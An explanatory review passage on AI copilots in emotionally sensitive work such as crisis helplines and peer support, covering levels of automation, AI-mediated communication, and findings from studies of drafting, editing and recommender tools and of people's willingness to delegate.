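# Human-AI collaboration in emotionally sensitive, relationship-based work: delegation, disclosure and the right level of autonomy

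## Relational work, its parties and the choices a designer faces

Human-AI collaboration in relationship-based work is the use of AI by people whose task depends on their relationship with someone else. Examples include crisis counsellors, doctors writing to patients, managers who must raise a painful matter with an employee, and people who owe a partner an apology. The AI may do as little as point out a sentence that sounds cold, or as much as hold the whole conversation. Research on the subject draws on communication studies, counselling, medicine and engineering, which has long studied how to split control between people and machines.

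A text helpline includes most of the elements of AI-assisted relational work. A counsellor might have three chats open. One client is worried about exams, another has gone quiet, and the third has just written that there is no point going on. A button next to each chat produces an AI-written draft reply, which the counsellor can send, rewrite or discard. An AI that proposes text or advice to a person who decides what goes out is called a copilot. This example is close to real practice. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp helpline in India with such a copilot, where one experienced counsellor often handled up to three clients at a time.

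### The user, the recipient and the AI

The counsellor is the user, the person who works with the AI. The client is the recipient, the person who receives the message, the care or the decision. These roles depend on who has the tool. *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt et al., 2026) mentions software that translates or summarises a chat for the client alone, out of the counsellor's sight, and in that case the client is the user.

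The distinction matters because the AI works for only one of the two. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and conduct the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, draws a similar line. It says the model should give weight to the instructions of its "principals" and act on their behalf. These include the operators who build products on the model and the users of those products. The model should also weigh the interests of third parties in a conversation, but it does not act for them. On a helpline, the organisation running the service would be the operator, the counsellor the user, and the client a third party. The client has the most to lose, but cannot switch the copilot off or see its drafts, and may not know that it exists. A designer therefore has to ask whether a draft that saves the counsellor a minute is also good for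 the client.

Steigerwald and colleagues sort counselling AI by its role in this pair. A bot can replace the counsellor, a simulator can play the client so that a trainee can practise, and an "augmentation" tool can assist the counsellor behind the scenes. They describe augmentation tools as leaving the communication between counsellor and client unaltered, yet they include drafting replies among the tools' uses. The description is hard to accept for drafting, because a client who reads three sentences from a language model is reading something the counsellor might never have written. It fits a tool that summarises old emails much better.

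### Relational tasks and high stakes

A task is relational if its value depends on who does it and on the bond between the people involved, as well as on the output. Resetting a customer's password is barely relational, because the customer only wants to get back in. Telling a patient that a scan has found a tumour is relational, even if a form letter would give the same facts as the patient's own doctor. Some researchers apply the word to a person's dealings with the AI itself. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) uses it to separate socially complex interactions from purely transactional ones. Here the relationship is always between people.

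Whether such a task is high-stakes depends on four features. The first two are severity, meaning how bad the harm could be, and reversibility, meaning whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic lists both in its constitution, along with the probability of harm, among the factors Claude should weigh when deciding what to do. The third is the recipient's vulnerability, since a clumsy sentence that barely bothers one reader can badly hurt another. The fourth is time pressure, which leaves less time for anyone to catch a mistake.

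The client in the third chat scores high on all four. An apology to a partner may be hard to take back, but its writer can usually wait a day before sending it. Email counselling also reaches vulnerable people, but the counsellor has time to think before answering. A safeguard that relies on careful reading should therefore help the email counsellor more than the one with three chats open.

*Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) draws on research in two settings to argue that asking whether an AI's output is right, which is enough for many uses, tells us less in relational work. One setting is advance care planning, in which people say what medical care they would want if they became unable to decide, and relatives and clinicians later have to interpret what they said. Participants considered prototypes of an AI agent that would represent their values at that point,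 and asked whether it would make *their* decision or the *right* decision. The two can differ, since someone may refuse a treatment that most doctors would recommend. An agent that accepted the treatment on that person's behalf would have failed at its job, even if the choice was medically sound.

Sim and Choo's other setting is peer support, where people help others through experiences they have had themselves. Participants judged AI-suggested replies less by their phrasing than by their effect on rapport and responsibility. They welcomed prompts that gave structure or a moment's relief, but were wary of directive suggestions, which seemed to move responsibility away from the supporter. For care planning, participants preferred a system with a fixed, narrow scope, because later reinterpretation could complicate a relative's decision, whereas in live peer support a rigid system disrupted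 the conversation.

This short position paper gives no counts, so it is better evidence of what people worry about than of how often a correct but unwelcome message does damage. Replies still need to be correct, because a warm reply that misses a suicide plan is a bad reply. A client in danger may also care more about getting good help quickly than about who worded it.

### Autonomy and initiative

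Autonomy is how much the AI does without a human's approval, from suggesting a phrase to sending a message. Initiative is whether it waits for a request or steps in by itself. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, treats them as separate design dimensions and combines them into four patterns of collaboration. The helpline could use all four.

| Autonomy | Initiative | Weiss's name | Example on a helpline |
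|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Instruction | The counsellor requests a draft, edits it and sends it. |
| High | Low | Delegation | At the end of a shift the counsellor orders case notes, and the AI writes and files them with no further approval. |
| Low | High | Assistance | The AI monitors the chat and alerts the counsellor, unasked, that the client has mentioned pills. It sends nothing to the client. |
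| High | High | Co-creation | The AI detects that a client has gone quiet and sends a check-in message on its own. |

The last of these names fits a helpline badly. Weiss means a partnership in which the human keeps reasserting judgement, and illustrates it with an analysis of research data that the user can revise along the way. On a helpline, the same combination can put a message in front of a distressed person before any human has seen it. Weiss also assumes the user is expert enough to assess the AI's output and says the patterns do not directly apply to novices, but many helplines rely on volunteers, some of them new.

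Other scales combine the two dimensions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an overview of ways to classify AI systems that act for people, includes a scale with a level at which the AI takes on a substantive role "but only when invoked by a human". The alert about pills is hard to place on such a scale because it comes uninvited, which suggests a higher level, even though the AI has done almost nothing.

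*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids the problem by defining autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Even at the paper's lowest level of autonomy, the agent may offer suggestions unprompted, but it can't carry them out until the user approves. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from capability and agency, which are easily confused with it. A very capable agent can still have to consult its user before every action. A better model would write better drafts for a helpline, but the helpline would not have to let it send them. Agency, as the paper uses the term, depends on the tools an agent can use. Software that can only run a calculator has little agency, but it may still run all day without supervision.

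Some evidence suggests that the difference between autonomy and initiative has practical effects. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* deals with systems that shift work between human and computer as they run. "Invocation authority" is the power to trigger such a shift, and it can lie with the operator, the computer, or both through mutual suggestions and approvals. The paper reports earlier findings that this authority and the type of automation each separately affect performance, workload and situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is going on. Those findings did not come from conversations with people in distress, but an unrequested alert would probably take some of a busy counsellor's attention too.

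### Levels of automation and the four functions

The idea of a scale of automation goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlling underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the best-known wording of its ten levels, the computer offers no help at level 1. At the next five levels, it lists the options (2), narrows them to a few (3), suggests one (4), carries out its suggestion if the human approves (5), or carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time (6). At levels 7 to 9, it acts without waiting for the human, then always informs them (7), informs them only if asked (8), or informs them only if it decides to (9). At level 10, it decides everything and acts on its own, ignoring the human.

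A single level of automation cannot describe a system that does several jobs at once. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They also stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A counsellor with a copilot writes less and spends more time reading and judging the copilot's text.

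On the helpline, gathering information is almost fully automatic. The chat software collects every message and passes it to the AI. It does not collect the client's tone of voice or what the counsellor remembers from last week, so everything the AI does next is done without that information.

A system can automate analysis while leaving the exchange itself to humans. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) describes a system for email counselling that analyses the correspondence alongside the counsellor without intervening in it. In the field test, counsellors exchanged 321 messages across 36 threads with 13 trained students who acted out realistic cases. The test therefore provides some evidence about which functions counsellors will adopt, but very little about real clients.

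A tool meant for analysis can also start to act without anyone deciding that it should. Crisis Text Line is a text service whose volunteers answer under the live supervision of mental health professionals. Crisis Text Line (2026) reports that it and its British affiliate, Shout, have supported more than 16 million conversations. The Daily Dot described an algorithm there that looks for words signalling a severe crisis, colours an explicit statement of suicidal intent orange, and moves it to the top of the queue. Colouring the message is analysis, but moving it is a decision and an action that affects how long everyone else waits. The move is easy to defend, since people at immediate risk should not queue behind people who are not. But a designer who treats the whole process as analysis may forget to check what happens to clients who express despair in unusual words.

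The counsellor in the opening example still decides and acts. Offering a single draft is level 4, and offering a choice of three would be level 3. If the helpline moved to level 6, with each draft going out after thirty seconds unless the counsellor stopped it, the counsellor would still have a veto in principle. But with three chats open, the thirty seconds might well run out while the counsellor was reading a different one.

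Sheridan later remarked with some concern that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Critics add that a single ladder makes it look as if more automation must always mean less human control. The ladder is still used, however. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it from undersea vehicles through driving automation to today's AI agents, and adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each one after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The same label can imply different levels of autonomy on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* sets this scale beside one on which the *AI* is the consultant and has a modest role, whereas a *user* who is a consultant has already let the agent take the lead.

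### AI-mediated communication

Automation research mostly studies the person operating the system. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) also considers the person who reads the message. It defines the term as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on behalf of one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. This definition covers the helpline copilot but excludes voice assistants such as Siri and a client's conversation with a bot that represents nobody. It also excludes the sorting algorithm at Crisis Text Line, because Hancock and colleagues leave out tools that rank or filter messages and support communication only indirectly.

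Cases within the definition vary in medium, in the goal the AI optimises for (such as seeming trustworthy or attractive), and in whether it works for the sender or the receiver. They also vary in autonomy and in magnitude, which is how much of the message the AI changes. A system can be high in one and low in the other. Autocorrect changes a letter or two without asking for approval, while the copilot may write an entire reply but does not send it.

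The definition also suggests another reason why correct wording is not enough. Hancock and colleagues note that the effort partners put into a relationship is crucial to maintaining it, and they ask whether an expression of intimacy or gratitude, such as an automated birthday greeting, loses value when an AI has helped to produce it. They expect the answer to depend on the relationship. People in business assume that others present themselves strategically, while romantic partners expect authenticity and might find the same help deceptive. This was a research agenda in 2020, when the everyday case was a short suggested reply in Gmail. The question is much more pressing now that a model can write an entire apology.

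### What the designer has to settle

Steigerwald and colleagues describe an AI's autonomy, visibility and role in counselling as deliberate design choices. For the counsellor with three chats open, the choices come to six:

- **Form of help:** whether the AI comments on what the counsellor has written, shows an example, or drafts the whole reply.
- **Scope of delegation:** which parts of the work go to the AI at all. A helpline might hand over the case notes and keep the replies.
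- **Autonomy:** what the AI may do without approval and, alongside that, whether it may step in unasked.
- **Disclosure:** whether the client learns that AI was involved, and in what way.
- **Review:** who checks the output, at what point, and who answers for a mistake.
- **Handover:** when a conversation or decision passes from the AI to a human, and whether a human is free to take it.

Each choice limits the others. If the AI sends messages by itself, a reviewer may see them only after the client has, and the helpline needs a way to bring a person in. If the AI only drafts, a person is already involved, but someone with three chats open may not read the drafts properly. A designer can also use adaptive delegation, which means changing what the AI does, and how freely, as the task, the people and the risk change. The copilot might draft whole replies to the client worried about exams, but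 only raise alerts in the chat where someone has written that there is no point going on.

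## Ways an AI can help during a conversation: edits, examples and drafts

A copilot can help with a reply in at least three ways. It can suggest changes to what the counsellor has written, show what another counsellor wrote at a similar moment, or draft the whole message. The AI has little autonomy in all three, but they differ in how much text it supplies and who writes first.

| | Edits | Examples | Drafts |
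|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The recipient's message and the user's reply so far | The chat so far | The chat so far, plus the service's guidelines |
| What the user sees | Sentences to insert or replace | Replies from earlier chats, with the messages that led to them | A complete reply |
| What the user does | Clicks a change in, rewords it or ignores it | Puts the idea into their own words | Sends, edits or discards it |
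| Where it breaks | Sentences that are untrue of the user | Long or unusual messages with no close match | Repetition, missed context, questions that come too soon |

Edits and drafts are good for different things because a supporter or counsellor who gets edits has usually decided what to say already, while one who asks for a draft may not have.

### Edits to the user's own reply

TalkLife is an online platform where people post about their troubles and other members answer. Few of those members have any training, and highly empathic replies are rare. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes HAILEY, a system that suggests ways to make members' replies more empathic.

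Suppose someone posts that their job gets more stressful every day, and a supporter types "Don't worry! I'm there for you." If the supporter clicks a prompt above the text box, a language model uses the post and the unfinished reply to suggest specific changes, each with its own button. Here it suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept either change, reword it, load other suggestions or ignore them. The replacement is a clear improvement because it acknowledges the stress instead of dismissing it. The added question is closer to advice, and some people would find it premature.

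The model is an adapted version of GPT-2, a language model that was already old at the time of the trial. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher numerical reward. Here the actions were sentence-level edits, and the reward rose when an edit made the reply more empathic and kept it fluent, coherent and specific to the post. The supporter can also ask for help before writing anything, in which case the AI writes all the suggested text.

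The trial ran from April to September 2021 with 300 TalkLife users. The researchers randomly gave 139 of them access to HAILEY, and the other 161 wrote unaided. Everyone had a short lesson on empathy and then answered ten existing posts. The trial took place outside TalkLife, so nobody in distress was waiting for the answers.

To measure empathy, the researchers showed pairs of replies to other TalkLife users, who found the AI-assisted reply more empathic 46.9% of the time and the unaided one 37.4% of the time, and rated the rest as equal. The researchers also used a classifier, a program that scores the empathy expressed in a text from 0 to 6. Assisted replies averaged 1.77 and unaided ones 1.48, which is the trial's headline gain of 19.6%.

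That gain is 0.29 points on a six-point scale, and both averages are near the bottom of it. The classifier may also overrate HAILEY's replies, because the system and the score are based on the same empathy scale, so training pushed the model towards sentences that the classifier scores highly. The human raters didn't have this bias, and they still preferred HAILEY's replies, though not overwhelmingly. Neither measure shows whether the person who wrote the post would have felt understood.

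The short lesson may have mattered as much as the software. The original TalkLife replies to the same posts averaged 1.11, against 1.48 for the trial's unaided group. Part of this gap must come from who volunteered, since people who sign up for a study on supportive writing probably care about it. But the gap is larger than the one HAILEY produced, and a short lesson is easy to provide. Sharma and colleagues point out that the effects of training usually fade, which is a reason to also offer help while people are writing.

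People who struggled to write replies seemed to gain most from HAILEY. Among the 91 participants who reported difficulty, those with assistance scored 38.9% higher than those without it (1.74 against 1.25), compared with 11.9% higher among the rest. However, the researchers asked about difficulty at the end, so anyone who found the task easy because of HAILEY would not be counted in the struggling group, and the assisted and unaided people in that group may not be comparable. A more reliable comparison uses the 95 people who said at the start that they had no experience of online peer support. Their gain was 33.7%, against 12.5% for the others, so the tool probably does help beginners more.

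Participants did not rely heavily on HAILEY. The researchers grouped 116 people who had access to it by how they used it. About 22% never consulted it, 56% consulted it often, and under 3% consulted it every time and always used its suggestions. Some inserted the suggestions directly, and others put the ideas in their own words. Those who never consulted it had the lowest scores, averaging 1.13. They also scored well below people who had no access to HAILEY, so their low scores may reflect less effort and don't show that refusing help hurt them.

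One participant complained that the suggestions kept assuming the supporter had been through the same thing as the person seeking help, a problem particular to relational work. The system can suggest "I know how difficult things can be at work" to a supporter who has never had a job. If the supporter accepts the suggestion, they tell a distressed stranger something false about their own life, and a short edit is easy to accept without noticing the error.

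The trial provides little evidence about crises because the researchers filtered out posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm before it began, by searching for related phrases. They applied the same filter to HAILEY's suggestions. One post still got through because its writer had put spaces between the letters of "cut". The result therefore applies to milder distress and doesn't show how such edits would work for a client who has just written that there is no point going on.

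A side experiment tested even less intrusive help by giving 30 further participants only an empathy score for their replies, with no suggested wording. Human ratings and the classifier's results differed on whether this helped, and participants found the score harder to act on than the edits. With only 30 people, this is a hint at best, but it fits the common experience of being told that an email sounds cold and not knowing which sentence to change.

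### Examples from earlier conversations

A tool can also help the user find something that worked before and leave all the writing to people. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (2025), tested such a tool at 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline. Unlike HAILEY, it was used in live chats with suicidal people.

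The tool has to recognise similar chats even when they share few words, so it uses sentence embeddings. A language model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and is trained so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. "I can't tell my mum" and "nobody at home knows about this" should get similar lists, although they have no words in common.

To compare two embeddings, the tool treats each as an arrow and measures the angle between them. This measure is the cosine similarity:

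$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Dividing by the lengths of both arrows means that only their directions count. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5, which gives 0.96, a near match. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is zero, so the similarity is zero. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

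When a counsellor clicked for help, the tool embedded the current conversation, compared it with 91,252 stored embeddings from 3,816 earlier chats, and offered the five closest matches to page through. Each match showed an earlier counsellor's reply and the three messages before it, so the counsellor could check whether the situations were alike. The researchers disabled copy and paste so that counsellors would rephrase what they found.

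Salmi and colleagues argue that using only human-written text, with a counsellor making the final decision, addresses the concern that an AI might produce harmful instructions. It does remove one source of them, but words that suited one person may be wrong for another. The quality check on the database was also loose. The helpline stored only chats that help seekers had rated positively, and an hour-long chat can get a good rating even if some of its messages were poor.

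The trial compared 27 counsellors who had the tool with 21 who did not. After each shift, the counsellors rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that they had been able to handle difficult situations. This measured self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own ability. The average was 7.54 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The researchers had calculated that they needed 74 counsellors, but many who signed up never filled in a questionnaire, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

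There is also no good evidence that the tool saved time. Counsellors took an average of 43.8 seconds to respond in chats where they used it and 47.3 seconds in other chats, again a difference that chance could explain. The chats where they used it were longer, averaging 66 minutes against 52 for the others. The researchers took this as a sign that counsellors turned to the tool when a chat was hard. That is plausible, but longer chats also give counsellors more chances to use the tool, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

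Counsellors opened the tool 188 times during the trial, about seven times each. Two of the researchers reviewed the 180 uses with intact data and judged whether any of the five suggestions was usable. They excluded uses that came during greetings and goodbyes, after the counsellor had already answered, or while the help seeker was still writing, which left 64. The tool had offered a usable suggestion in 53 of these (83%). Counsellors copied a suggestion in 15 of the 53 cases, borrowed parts of one in 21, and wrote something different in 17.

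The search worked fairly well when counsellors used it as intended, but they usually didn't. Some were probably testing it, and those who clicked after replying may have wanted to compare their answer with someone else's. If so, the tool would be more useful for learning than for helping a counsellor who is stuck. Salmi and colleagues suggest using it in training and having it activate automatically when a counsellor has been inactive for a while.

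The tool did best with short questions and common situations, such as a help seeker who was reluctant to tell people around them about their suicidal thoughts. Long, personal accounts were harder to match, and they tended to bring up equally long passages that a counsellor had no time to read. Yet a counsellor might most want another opinion on a long and unusual story. One attraction of full drafts is that a model can write them without finding a similar case in a database.

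### Full drafts on request

The copilot at the Vandrevala Foundation's WhatsApp helpline in India supplies the most text. Its drafts follow the helpline's training guidelines and appear in a separate panel. The helpline introduced it in March 2025 and has since made it available to more than 200 counsellors.

Pham and colleagues examined 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent while using the copilot during its first seven months. To study how counsellors edited the drafts, they excluded the 70.5% of messages where the counsellor had rejected the draft or sent it almost unchanged. They counted a draft as almost unchanged if it scored above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1 on BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases the draft and the sent message share.

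The 70.5% includes both drafts that counsellors discarded and drafts they sent unchanged, so it should not be read as an acceptance rate. A helpline would most want to know how many fell into each group, because counsellors might have sent the unchanged drafts without reading them.

Counsellors deleted a question in 55.0% of the remaining 27,778 messages, making this the most common change. They removed empathy statements in 33.5%, reworded questions in 25.7%, made the text more specific in 16.5% and added empathy in 7.5%. A message could fall into several of these groups. A language model sorted the messages, and the researchers checked a random sample by hand. The rewrites were substantial, with final messages scoring only about 0.5 on BLEU against the drafts for most kinds of edit.

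Many of the published drafts contain a line of sympathy, a line of encouragement and a question at the end. Counsellors the researchers observed often removed or softened questions early in a conversation so that the client could lead. A question at the end of every message can make a conversation feel like an intake form. Other counsellors liked the questions, so a copilot that left them out of its drafts would not suit everyone.

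These counsellors removed empathy statements more than four times as often as they added them, which is more surprising because HAILEY was designed to add empathy. In one case, the draft opened by saying that the client was managing a lot alone, and the counsellor kept only the question that followed. The most likely explanation is that TalkLife's untrained supporters write too little explicit sympathy, while the copilot's drafts contain too much. If so, a score that rises with every warm phrase is a poor target for a drafting tool, because "I can only imagine how hard this is" may comfort a client once and sound automatic the third time.

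Counsellors still liked the copilot. In a survey of 56 of them, 98.2% rated it helpful or extremely helpful, and 89.3% said they would probably keep using it. Around 80% said it made them more efficient, and nearly as many said it reduced their stress. They most valued its help with framing sentences, which 83.9% reported. In the open answers, the most frequently mentioned benefit was empathic phrasing. One counsellor said they tended to speed up and forget the empathy, and the draft reminded them. Others said the drafts mentioned details they had missed, such as the absence of a client's husband from her story.

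These figures are probably somewhat too favourable. In April and May 2025, the researchers surveyed only counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, which left out anyone who had tried it and given up. The helpline's leaders also helped recruit respondents, and volunteers may hesitate to criticise a tool their organisation encourages. The 20 interviews, which included people who had never used the copilot, were more mixed. Authenticity came up in 90% of them, while only 10.7% of survey respondents raised it unprompted. One counsellor said of the drafts, "They're still not my sentences". More than half of the interviewees worried about losing their own skills, though 69.6% of survey respondents thought the copilot had improved theirs. Studies in other fields have since tried to measure such losses directly.

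Repetition was the most frequent complaint in the survey's open answers (23.2%), followed by poor grasp of context (17.9%). Some counsellors said the copilot moved to coping techniques before the client had finished explaining. Counsellors also reported less accurate content when they were handling several cases at once. The study gives no figure for how common this was, but it is worrying because handling several chats at once is a main reason for wanting a copilot.

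In interviews for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026), young adults who had experienced suicidal thoughts said they disliked counselling that felt robotic or insufficiently tailored to them. Counsellors can write that way without AI. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) found that clients of the Indian helpline suspected an AI in 1.5% of conversations where counsellors used none. But a tool that gives dozens of counsellors the same phrases could make the problem worse.

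A drafting model can fit its setting better if it learns from data from the service that will use it. *CARE* (2026) does this with a response engine for counsellors at Sahar, a chat line for Hebrew and Arabic speakers, using the line's crisis conversations in both languages. Local data should help the model match idiom and the way the service trains its staff to respond, but it won't reveal what a particular client meant by going quiet.

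Respondents disagreed most about how much the copilot helped with suicidal clients. When Pham and colleagues asked where it was most and least helpful, 19.6% said it helped most in cases of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and 14.3% said it helped least in those cases. Experience seems to explain part of the disagreement. Only 45% of counsellors with under six months' experience agreed that the copilot helped them keep clients physically safe, compared with 85.7% of those with more than three years. But the groups are tiny, and the 85.7% represents six out of seven people.

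Beginners did not want the most help with the most frightening chats, and the interviews suggest a reason. An experienced counsellor who often had three clients at a time valued the extra safety checks that the copilot proposed. A newer counsellor, who dealt with one client at a time, preferred to concentrate on that person in a high-risk chat and could write a better response in the time the copilot took to produce one. The difference may be partly due to workload, since a draft is more useful to someone who has to divide their attention anyway.

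The study has no data on clients' distress, their satisfaction or whether they stayed in the conversation, so it can't show whether they were better off. The researchers acknowledge that acceptance by counsellors isn't enough. They also mention earlier work at the same helpline in which counsellors with a copilot did better on 23 measures of quality. That would be the most relevant evidence, but they cite no publication for it and give no effect sizes or description of the measures, so readers can't rely on it much until someone can check it.

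### Attention and rapport

*The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026) examined what it is like to receive a suggestion while another person is watching, which none of the studies so far shows. It tested two versions of a tool for research interviews over video. One offered a short summary and a few keywords when the interviewer asked. The other offered complete follow-up questions automatically, as soon as the interviewee seemed to have finished an answer. Eighteen interviewers each ran three practice interviews, one unaided and one with each version. The same research assistant played the interviewee every time, and the interviewers believed this person was an ordinary participant.

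Interviewers asked more follow-up questions with either version, averaging 9.8 with the keywords and 8.7 with the full questions, compared with 5.8 unaided. About three of these came from the AI, and the interviewers still asked roughly as many questions of their own as before. They also rated the assisted interviews as slightly better. Some of this improvement may come from practice and familiarity, because the unaided interview always came first and the interviewers already knew the interviewee by the second and third.

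The main drawback was that suggestions took attention, and good ones could take more than bad ones. An interviewer can dismiss a useless question at a glance but has to compare a promising one with whatever they were about to ask, while the other person is still talking. Several described this as juggling, and one said that an AI idea could "paint over" her own before she had fully formed it. However, scores on the standard mental workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Either the extra questions and the relief of having a fallback offset the effort, or 18 people were too few to show a difference.

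The interviewers felt that pauses hurt rapport. Keywords took an average of 3.3 seconds to appear and full questions took 1.9 seconds, which is slow for a conversation. The interviewee couldn't see what the interviewer was waiting for, and interviewers worried about how the silence looked. The researchers did not ask for the interviewee's view, so this is evidence that the interviewers were uncomfortable, not that the relationship was damaged. The topics were also mild, such as time management and teamwork.

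A three-second delay matters little on a text helpline. The Dutch counsellors took around 45 seconds to answer even without AI, so people would hardly notice three more. On a phone or video call, they would hear the same delay as a pause. A design that works in chat may therefore fail in speech, and some of the Indian counsellors expected to move from chat to calls.

Interviewers accepted the tool as an assistant but resented feeling examined by it. When it suggested moving on from a subject they wanted to explore, some began to doubt themselves, which distracted them. This finding probably does carry over to counselling. A counsellor who has just decided to sit with a client's grief could react the same way to a draft full of coping techniques.

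### Timing and size of the help

HAILEY, the Dutch tool and the Indian copilot all helped only when the user asked. This protects the user's attention, but it works only if people know when they need help and have a moment to request it. The mistimed clicks at the Dutch helpline show that they often don't. Unrequested help has drawbacks too, and the interviewers disagreed about which they preferred. One of them wanted to keep control when she had a clear line of questioning and wanted the tool to offer help unprompted when she felt scattered. This is sensible but hard to build, because the software would have to detect which state she was in. Salmi and colleagues' idea of prompting after a period of inactivity is a crude version, because a silent counsellor may be thinking.

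The right size for a suggestion seems to depend on what the user already has in mind. A full sentence helps someone who is stuck, and one interviewer found it calming to know that she could read the question out if she panicked. Keywords and edits suit someone who knows roughly what to say and wants to say it in their own voice. Larger suggestions save more writing but take longer to read and can contain more mistakes. Pham and colleagues suspect that complete drafts favour speed over the counsellor's engagement, and they propose trying smaller parts instead, such as a single empathic phrase or a safety flag. They also suggest limiting how often a counsellor can use the copilot, or at which stage of a chat.

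Their suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence can't yet confirm it. None of these studies directly compared edits, examples and drafts. HAILEY raised an empathy score among untrained volunteers answering old posts. The Dutch trial found no change in the confidence of helpline counsellors during live shifts. The Indian study recorded what counsellors thought and what they deleted, with no control group. The trials measured different things in different people, so they don't show that edits work and examples don't. The interview study came closest to a comparison, but it changed timing and size together, so it can't show which mattered.

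A fair test would give the same counsellors each kind of help in comparable chats and ask clients to rate the chats afterwards. Collecting ratings need not be difficult, since the Dutch helpline already does it and used the ratings to choose chats for its database. The trial did not report whether clients gave higher ratings when their counsellors had the tool.

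## What people will and will not hand over

The designers of the tools used at the Dutch and Indian helplines had already decided that a counsellor would choose what each client received. How counsellors used those tools therefore shows little about how much of their work they would have handed over if given the choice. Other researchers have asked people directly, or looked at what they choose to bring to an AI.

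### The parts of a delegated task

A person can hand over the writing of a message and keep the decision to send it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, divide delegation into four parts that can vary separately:

- **Execution** is how much of the task the AI performs.
- **Collaboration** is how far the person stays involved along the way.
- **Leadership** is how much the AI directs the activity.
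- **Authority** is whether a person can still approve, review or override the actions that matter.

When a manager investigates a bullying complaint, an AI could draft the invitations, propose interview questions and write up the notes, while the manager decides whom to see, what to believe and what to do. The AI then does much of the execution but has almost no leadership or authority. Alternatively, the AI could set the order of the interviews and tell the manager what to ask, but write none of the report. If the manager followed its instructions, the manager would do nearly all the work but very little of the thinking.

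An AI's autonomy depends mostly on how much it is allowed to decide, not on how much of the work it does. So when someone tells a researcher that they want an AI to do "a lot" of a task, they may mean that it should do most of the typing or that it should work unsupervised.

### Willingness by area of life

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each respondent one from each area, chosen at random. This gave them 2,601 answers and let them compare the same person's answers about, say, booking a flight and coping with stress. Respondents imagined an AI that could do the whole task and chose how much of it they would want the AI to do, from none (0) to all (4).

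| Area | Average (0–4) | Two of its five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking trips, making packing lists |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language, coding |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, checking for gas leaks |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Budgeting, cancelling subscriptions |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Claiming expenses, drafting performance reviews |
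| Physical health | 1.95 | Explaining symptoms, planning workouts |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories, editing video |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Journalling, finding ways to cope with stress |

Respondents were by far the least willing to use AI for mental health, where they wanted no AI at all in 31.8% of cases, about three times as often as for travel. They also trusted AI agents least in this area. Across all the scenarios, average trust was 3.02 out of 5 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human-AI team. Respondents therefore trusted the team noticeably more than an AI alone, but about as much as a human alone.

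Besides drafting messages and scheduling appointments, the communication tasks were translation, summarising conversations and dealing with customer service, where there is hardly a bond to protect. The high score for communication therefore doesn't show that people are happy to let an AI handle their relationships. The mental health tasks are also an imperfect match for relational work, because a journal has no recipient who might feel short-changed.

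The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each factor related to the amount of automation people wanted, holding the other factors constant. Trust in the AI had the strongest relationship, and people wanted 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust. They also wanted more if they wanted the AI to lead (0.20 per point), had already used AI for the task (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). People who worried that automation would make their life less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less (−0.08 per point). Privacy concerns were not separately related to how much automation people wanted, although they were among the highest for mental health tasks.

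The result for trust is close to circular, since people who trust an AI to complete a task will be more willing to let it. A more interesting result is that respondents' ratings of how much each task affected the wellbeing of people they cared about had no clear relationship with how much they would hand over (−0.02, p = 0.39). They may still have taken those people into account. If they trusted AI less with tasks that affected their family, that effect would appear in the model as an effect of trust. The model also averages over all nine areas, so a concern that matters only in emotional tasks could easily be missed.

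People who thought a task needed more collaboration with the AI did not want it to do any less of the work. This gives some support for treating execution and collaboration as separate, but respondents rated how much collaboration the task would need, not how much they wanted. Wheeler and colleagues did not have respondents rate authority, and added it only after reading what they wrote.

### Help with distress, and someone to book the appointment

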